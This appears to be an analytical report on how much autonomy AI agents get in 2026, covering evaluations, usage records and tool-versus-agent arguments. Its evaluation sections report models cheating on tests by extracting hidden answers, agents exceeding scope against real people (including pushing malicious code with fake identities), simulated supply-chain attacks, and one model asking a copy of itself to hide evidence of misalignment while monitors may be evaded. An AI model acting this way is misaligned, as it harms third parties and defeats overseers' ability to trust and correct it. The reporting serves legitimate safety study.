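In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated too often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had detected a lower rate of cheating in every other public model that it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

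| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

The range is wide because few of METR's tasks are long, and those few largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. If successes achieved by cheating count, the curve stays high throughout the test and reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

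None of the three figures cleanly measures what Sol can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure can understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting cheating as success measures whether Sol can pass by any means. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

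An employer has to care about the method as well as the result. A clerk can make the books balance by altering the ledger, and a more skilled clerk would be harder to catch. However, the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it.

### Tests of whether agents stay within scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, saw agents exceed their authorised scope on the live internet in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

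| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

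These percentages are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because 44 clean runs could not rule out a rate of about 7% even if they had all come from the same model.

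The set-up also contributed to the behaviour. Mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge, though agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the lack of monitoring, while Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

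*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, describes how AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, this time with simulated software maintainers. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

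Astra did better in a different simulation that Socket also describes. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. The flagged actions included using a credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. Astra's lower count fits OpenAI's claim that it stays within its scope better than Sol.

The two results are compatible. AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as a willingness to overstep, so a more skilful model could complete more of them without attempting more. The larger simulation also covered a much wider range of work. Which result matters more depends on what the model will be used for.

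Astra had about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. If each flag cost the invoice firm €5,000, that rate would be well below the one failure in 225 batches that the firm can accept from a model acting alone. If each cost €5 million, the rate would be about 140 times too high.

### When a model recognises the test

METR saw signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Testers can also accidentally reveal which test they are running. The Princeton team discovered that agents had learned from its folder names that they were working on GAIA, and removed the clue.

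AISI's incident raises the possibility that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because an agent that believes its targets are fictional may do things it would not do to real people. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, and the evidence it has analysed so far is mixed. A scope test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

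Reading the model's written reasoning is one way to find out what it believes about its situation. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, and METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against it. If training punishes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But in some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warns that a later model showing far less misconduct may only have learned to evade the monitors, and an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out. Astra's lower number of flags could have the same explanation. METR's evidence on Sol consists of observations, not a measured decline in how well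 monitors can read its reasoning. Such a decline would fit what Mills's sources said about hidden reasoning in the strongest internal models.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Easy marking, full marks and missing safeguards

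Most of these tests use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, unlike much real work. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, whereas in real work a single wrong payment can be costly. METR acknowledges the problem and has found that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

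The tests also can't measure the strongest models precisely. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks extend the scale, but equal steps on it may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

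In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The update covers public models and gives no figures for those that companies have held back.

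AISI measured its rates for Astra without the filters that OpenAI puts on the public version. Testing without safeguards is a better way to find out what a model can do, but a worse way to predict what customers will see. The rates are more relevant to developers and trusted testers who use the model without those filters, and to anyone deciding how much depends on the filters working.

A single failure rate can also combine incompetence with deliberate overstepping. On τ-bench, an agent that miscalculates a refund and one that knowingly ignores the refund policy both break a rule. Under METR's usual scoring, a model that runs out of ideas and one that steals the answer both fail. More capability should reduce miscalculations, but it may also make a model better at getting around rules. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, testers can check whether an agent still oversteps when it has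 a legitimate way to finish the task. AISI's misconfigured prompts accidentally came close to providing this comparison. Some agents overstepped even with the right instructions, so fixing the prompts would probably not have been enough to prevent overstepping.

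## Usage records and surveys: how much autonomy AI systems are given

Controlled tests measure what a model does when evaluators give it a task and don't intervene. Companies that sell models also keep records of real use, which show how long customers let a model work, how often they stop it and what they let it access. Surveys can add people's reasons for these choices, although people's accounts of their own habits are less accurate than logs.

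Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains some of the most detailed public usage records. They come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the company's API, through which other firms build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it can see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. It took a random sample of 998,481 of these calls. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting them.

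### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it then fell to about 42 minutes partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

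The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic inferred that users could have given the existing models more freedom earlier. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded from these two results that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

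Neither result is strong evidence for an overhang. Users may move to a new model gradually, which would smooth out any jump, and Anthropic was improving the Claude Code software throughout. The staff figures would look the same without an overhang. If the model succeeded twice as often on hard tasks, people may have intervened less because it needed less help, in which case its freedom only kept pace with its ability.

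Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 42-minute turn, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while a turn's length is the time Claude actually ran. If Claude can do a person's five-hour job in 40 minutes, a 42-minute turn may already use all the capability METR measured. METR's agents also worked without human help and with no real consequences, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

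The five-hour figure is also for a 50% success rate. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes. Some of the apparently unused ability is therefore too unreliable to use without supervision.

### Approving, watching and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a steady accumulation of trust, though it adds that some users may only have been changing a default that didn't suit them.

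The rise may also partly reflect which users kept using the tool. Anthropic's figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking every action in advance and started watching the work as it happened. An accounts clerk could similarly stop signing each payment order and instead watch the agent make payments, ready to intervene. This gives the agent more freedom without ending oversight, but it works only if the clerk can stop or reverse a bad payment in time.

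Only some of the reasons users interrupt Claude involve doubt about the quality of its work. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted.

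Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). Short turns are poor evidence of distrust, because even a perfectly reliable agent would have to stop for some of these reasons, such as to find out which of two acceptable designs its user prefers.

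High approval rates are equally hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. They may be approving out of habit, or they may be reading each request carefully and finding that most are harmless. To tell the two apart, a company could plant some harmful requests and see how many the reviewers reject.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners decide what to let agents do. Their accounts suggest that their oversight varied with the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent, and time pressure. About a quarter (26.2%) reported watching which files the agent read. One participant said that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Time pressure makes the usage records harder to interpret, because somebody in a hurry may give an agent more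 freedom without trusting it any more.

### How businesses restrict their agents

In Anthropic's API records, which cover thousands of business customers, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

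These figures are rough. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised calls may be lower, but customers may also check the work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The 0.8% is a share of actions, not agents, so it can understate how much control agents have. An agent that looked up 124 records and then paid one supplier would have the same rate, even though it controlled the money.

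People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If distrust alone determined oversight, people would presumably supervise difficult work more closely. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

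Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that code is comparatively easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take nearly as much expertise as producing it, so trust may develop more slowly there.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build business agents how they restrict them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in regular use or in a pilot, and 60 of these answered a question about autonomy. Among the 60, 68% reported that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five.

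Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out their agent's workflow in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can only read the live system, so it writes reports and engineers make the repairs. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

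Most of these restrictions were deliberate. When asked about the main challenge in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Keeping runs short is a sensible response to unreliability. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. The teams also mentioned the complexity of the problem and the delay that extra steps cause.

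Ignorance and cost are unlikely explanations in this group. The respondents build agents for a living, 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used leading commercial models, and teams considered the running costs negligible compared with the wages of the experts involved.

The sample has weaknesses. The researchers recruited through their own networks and events for agent developers, and with 60 answers, chance alone could move the 68% by about 12 percentage points either way. They present the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The study appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, but it still used the 2025 data. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed agents, which could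 show whether firms have loosened the limits.

### Heavy users and typical users

The sevenfold difference that Osborne cites comes from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which measures a different kind of gap, the one between heavy and typical users. It counts the reasoning tokens (fragments of text that a model generates while working towards an answer) used by subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan with the same features for everyone. A "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

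Per message, the power user's figure was almost three times the typical user's, so a large part of the sevenfold difference comes from sending more messages, perhaps two to three times as many, rather than from asking harder questions.

A difference of this kind would exist even if everybody used ChatGPT as much as they needed. The heaviest users of a telephone or a dictionary also use it far more than the median owner, but that does not mean the median owner uses it too little. OpenAI concedes that comparing users is an imperfect proxy for the overhang because it does not measure the most the tools can do. It argues that the true overhang is probably larger, since the comparison leaves out its most expensive plan and abilities available only through its API.

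heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds two criticisms. Counts of reasoning tokens do not show that anyone became more productive, and OpenAI itself would be the main beneficiary if people used its products more. A token count can also rise because a question is badly worded or because the model pursues a wrong idea at length.

OpenAI's figures on individual tools come closer to measuring how many users don't know a tool exists. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. The German outlet objects that the 19% may have no data to analyse. Even if all of them were unaware of the tool, the other 81% had used it at least once. Some of those users may then have given up on it, possibly because of poor results, lack of practice or lack of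 need.

Social scientists have adopted AI agents much more slowly than chatbots. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Most of the other 80% had encountered AI, so complete unfamiliarity with it explains little of the difference. The low figure does not necessarily mean that researchers distrust agents, because a coding agent may require new software and skills, while a chatbot needs only a browser.

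### Tasks that AI could do and tasks that people give it

In 2026, Anthropic also compared the tasks that AI could in theory speed up with the tasks it saw people using Claude for. It used a US government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. For theoretical ability, it used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They rated a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In computing and mathematical jobs, the theoretical score was 94%, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%.

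Those percentages count different things. Anthropic gave full weight to a task that people automated completely and half weight to one where Claude only assisted. If people used Claude's help for two-thirds of the tasks and fully automated none, coverage would be 33%. The records also exclude work that people gave to other companies' models. A model can halve the time a job takes, and so raise the theoretical rating, without being fit to do the job alone. The gap between the two figures could therefore be large even if people used AI about as much as its abilities justify.

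Anthropic gives several reasons why people might use AI for less than it could do in theory, including limits in the model, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the need for people to check results. Anthropic had not seen Claude authorise drug refills and give pharmacies prescription information, although this task has the top theoretical rating. A doctor who knows that Claude could help may still have to sign the prescription by law, and her prescribing software may not connect to Claude.

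Reliability probably explains part of the shortfall too. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Users who notice this have a good reason to give Claude the shorter tasks and do the longer ones themselves.

### How much freedom the laboratories give their own models

Employees of AI companies know the tools well and often have access to models that the public cannot use. If ignorance were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be small among these employees.

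In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some work that would take an experienced researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) describes the same figure as covering tasks that took agents four to eight hours, which would be a different finding because agents and people can work at very different speeds. In either case, the figure covers only successful tasks and doesn't distinguish between quickly answering a question and rescuing a failing task.

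High-level planning remained a small part of the agents' work. Fortune reports that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". The hesitant users almost certainly knew about the agents, but they may have lacked practice in managing them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown, so eWeek cautions that it is difficult to say how much of the increase came from agents.

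Anthropic's figures rose much faster. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large chunks under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

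Agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform work with little human review, but an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion made that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human.

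The increase from under 1% to 26% does not measure how much of the gap closed. Claude may have taken on more work because staff trusted it more, because newer versions could do more, or because the monitors made mistakes less harmful. The company also chose to publish these figures about itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

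Asking staff directly may not give better answers. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its employees about their use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also cited its own earlier research, in which it had difficulty getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

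### When checking can't keep up

An employer who wants people to check everything a model produces may find that those people don't have enough time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. The company compares the situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If a firm's staff spend eight hours preparing payments and two hours checking them, a model that prepares payments instantly makes the whole process five times faster, and any further gain has to come from speeding up the checking.

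*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company that faced this problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues can review before it is merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

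Output per developer roughly doubled in the tenth month. AI use accounts for only part of this increase. After allowing for changes affecting the whole company, the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

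| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share approved by people without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled and the share without human review had risen from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many now received no human review. With too few reviewers to keep up, the company let more code through without them rather than limiting output to what people could check.

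Quality did not obviously drop afterwards. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. If this measure is accurate, the company may previously have been checking more than it needed to. But He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects, breakdowns and maintenance problems, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and placed no limits on spending, so the researchers consider its gains closer to an upper bound than an average.

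Evidence from public software projects is less clear-cut. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors could be responsible for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. AI therefore does not explain all of the missing review.

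Reviewing AI-written code may take more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. Keeping a model in a contained role therefore takes more effort, and a firm under pressure to deliver may stop reviewing the code rather than stop using the model.

### How much of the gap is distrust

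Many surveys establish what an agent can do but not why people limit it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at a software organisation, one questionnaire found that 32 of 33 respondents (97%) had an agent they said could take actions such as editing files or running commands. But the question was "Can the agent execute actions?", so respondents could say yes because of abilities they had never used. The answers also don't show how closely anyone supervised the agents. The result therefore doesn't show that 97% of developers let AI act for them.

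The possible causes are easier to separate in groups for whom some of them are unlikely. Users with 750 Claude Code sessions must know the product well, yet they still left full auto-approval off in more than half of their sessions, so ignorance can't explain much of that. Habit might, because manual approval is the default, but these users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so many were evidently paying attention. The business teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also knew their tools, could afford them and had chosen suitable tasks. They still gave their agents little autonomy, and their main difficulty was reliability.

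Distrust is probably the biggest reason people do not let agents act alone, at least where mistakes matter. Much of this distrust seems justified. A team that stops its agent after ten steps because errors accumulate is responding to a real weakness in the model, which staff training would not fix. However, the evidence is strongest for 2025 and comes mostly from people who build software.

Poor fit, lack of practice and ignorance of the tools are more plausible explanations than distrust for differences in how much people use chatbots, although OpenAI's figures can't separate them. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter but never opens the data-analysis tool is not refusing to trust it with anything dangerous. Cost also matters. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and many firms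 would have stopped paying long before it reached that level.

Time pressure can also hide distrust. After its reviewers' workload had doubled, the company let a third of its pull requests through without human review, and nothing in the data shows that the reviewers had come to trust the code. An increase in autonomy may therefore mean that people trust a model more, or only that they had no time to check its work.

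None of these data sets makes it possible to calculate each cause's percentage share, and none covers models that developers have shelved, for which customers' habits, budgets and knowledge play no part. For models already on sale, Anthropic could separate habit from distrust by turning auto-approval on by default for a random group of experienced users working on low-risk projects. If most left it on, the old default had been limiting their use of it, but if most switched it off, they had wanted to check the work.

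## Arguments and scenario studies: what a lasting gap would do

Suppose developers kept their strongest models in contained roles for years, so that people had the models' answers and drafts but the models did not act on their own. Long before such models existed, researchers were arguing about whether this would be enough.

### Can a tool replace an agent?

The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI. It expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing a goal, so it was trying to work out how to specify a harmless one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

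His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent both calculate from their data which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Most software calculates and acts in separate steps, so a programmer can leave out the second. For example, an invoice tool would list the payments it recommends, and a clerk would make them.

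Karnofsky also answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could report what it needed and why, and people could drop particular review steps once experience showed that this was safe. If it helped to improve its own design, the process could stop after a set number of rounds, leaving a better tool. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to gain power quickly, but thought such a person would also ignore advice about harmless goals, so protection against them would have to come from security.

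Karnofsky expected a tool to be honest because nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to mislead anyone. That reasoning fits Google Maps better than the models of 2026. Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating to get them. Confining such a model to drafting would keep it from acting, but it might still game the score in what it drafts.

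The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would outcompete tools. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. An agent can replace both the tool and the person who carries out its suggestions, and that person may become a worse check over time. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Chess players could see this happening because every game has a result, but a firm might not find out for years that its clerk had become worse than the model at spotting fraud.

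Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which examples to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next can learn more than one that only uses the data it is given. An agent can also act as a tool by answering a question and doing nothing else, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act.

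But most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine or how fast to adjust a network during training. A model can make all of these choices without being able to make payments. His argument is stronger for learning that depends on the outside world, such as running laboratory experiments. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such fears can outweigh commercial pressure, at least for a time.

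Tools can also turn into agents gradually. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answered a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers were reliable. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's own advice may encourage this. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, one of the most effective resources the plan can include is the tool itself. The invoice model might truthfully report that the firm would save most by giving it access to the bank. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whatever its developers intended.

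### Bounded services and an AI without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed something between a tool and a general agent. He imagined many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing a broad goal.

Drexler distinguished three ways for people to be involved: participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it and stepping in when something looks wrong. Only participation necessarily slows the work. Basic AI research could therefore run at machine speed under human guidance, because a new training method does not affect the outside world until someone uses it to build an application.

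Anthropic's internal platform, where an automatic monitor does most of the checking, partly fits this description. But Drexler's argument depends on a secure boundary between research and the outside world, which AISI's July 2026 tests lacked.

The fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found in ordinary businesses also resemble Drexler's services. But the teams mostly used general-purpose models in them, so the limits came from the surrounding software. A model that got around that software would still have all its other abilities.

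Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to design AI to have the honesty that Karnofsky assumed. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means of acting) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Restricting an AI to a contained role limits only its affordances. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would output only probabilities.

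It would have two parts. A world model would generate possible explanations of the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit it well. An inference machine would average over these explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan from one to the next. A hidden goal would also make an explanation longer. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability before the system considers any data, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely.

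Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. The invoice firm could use such estimates to choose which batches the clerk checks, but they would have to indicate risk more reliably than the confidence ratings that agents gave in the Princeton tests.

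The Scientist AI is a research plan, and when Bengio and colleagues wrote it, researchers had tried its inference methods only on small, specialised theories. They acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. A guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its builders would have to keep up with the companies that build agents. Gwern's economic argument applies to those builders too, since many customers would rather buy the agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone won't be enough and call for legislation and international treaties.

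### What it costs to work at human speed

Amdahl's law shows how much speed a firm gives up by keeping people involved. If people do a share h of a job at their usual pace and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster.

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, and AI does all but 10 hours of the work 50 times faster. The job now takes 11.8 hours, 10 of which are still human work. That is about 8.5 times faster overall, and even an infinitely fast model could not make the job more than 10 times faster.

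| Share of the job at human speed | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

A rival that removed people entirely would get the 50-fold speed-up and finish in two hours, 5.9 times as fast as the firm that kept them for 10% of the work. If the AI were 500 times as fast as people, the rival would finish about 51 times as fast as the firm. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as models get faster, even if people cost no more than before.

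The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that all the human work is necessary. If the 10 hours consisted of checking separate batches, the firm could spend money on more clerks to save time. It could also check only one batch in ten. The job would then take 2.8 hours, almost 36 times faster than at the start, but a clerk who catches 90% of the failures in the batches they read would catch only 9% of all failures.

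Speed also matters more in some kinds of work than in others. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. A firm with 30 days to pay its suppliers gains little by paying them in seconds. Drexler argues that competition will push people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as launching defensive missiles, but gives them little reason to hand over strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose between them.

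Human speed limits progress least when a machine can check the answer. With a formal proof in mathematics, people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. If a proof would take a mathematician 1,000 hours and confirming the statement takes one, the work can go at most 1,000 times faster, instead of 10. Software with thorough automated tests has some of the same advantage, though tests can miss faults that a proof would rule out.

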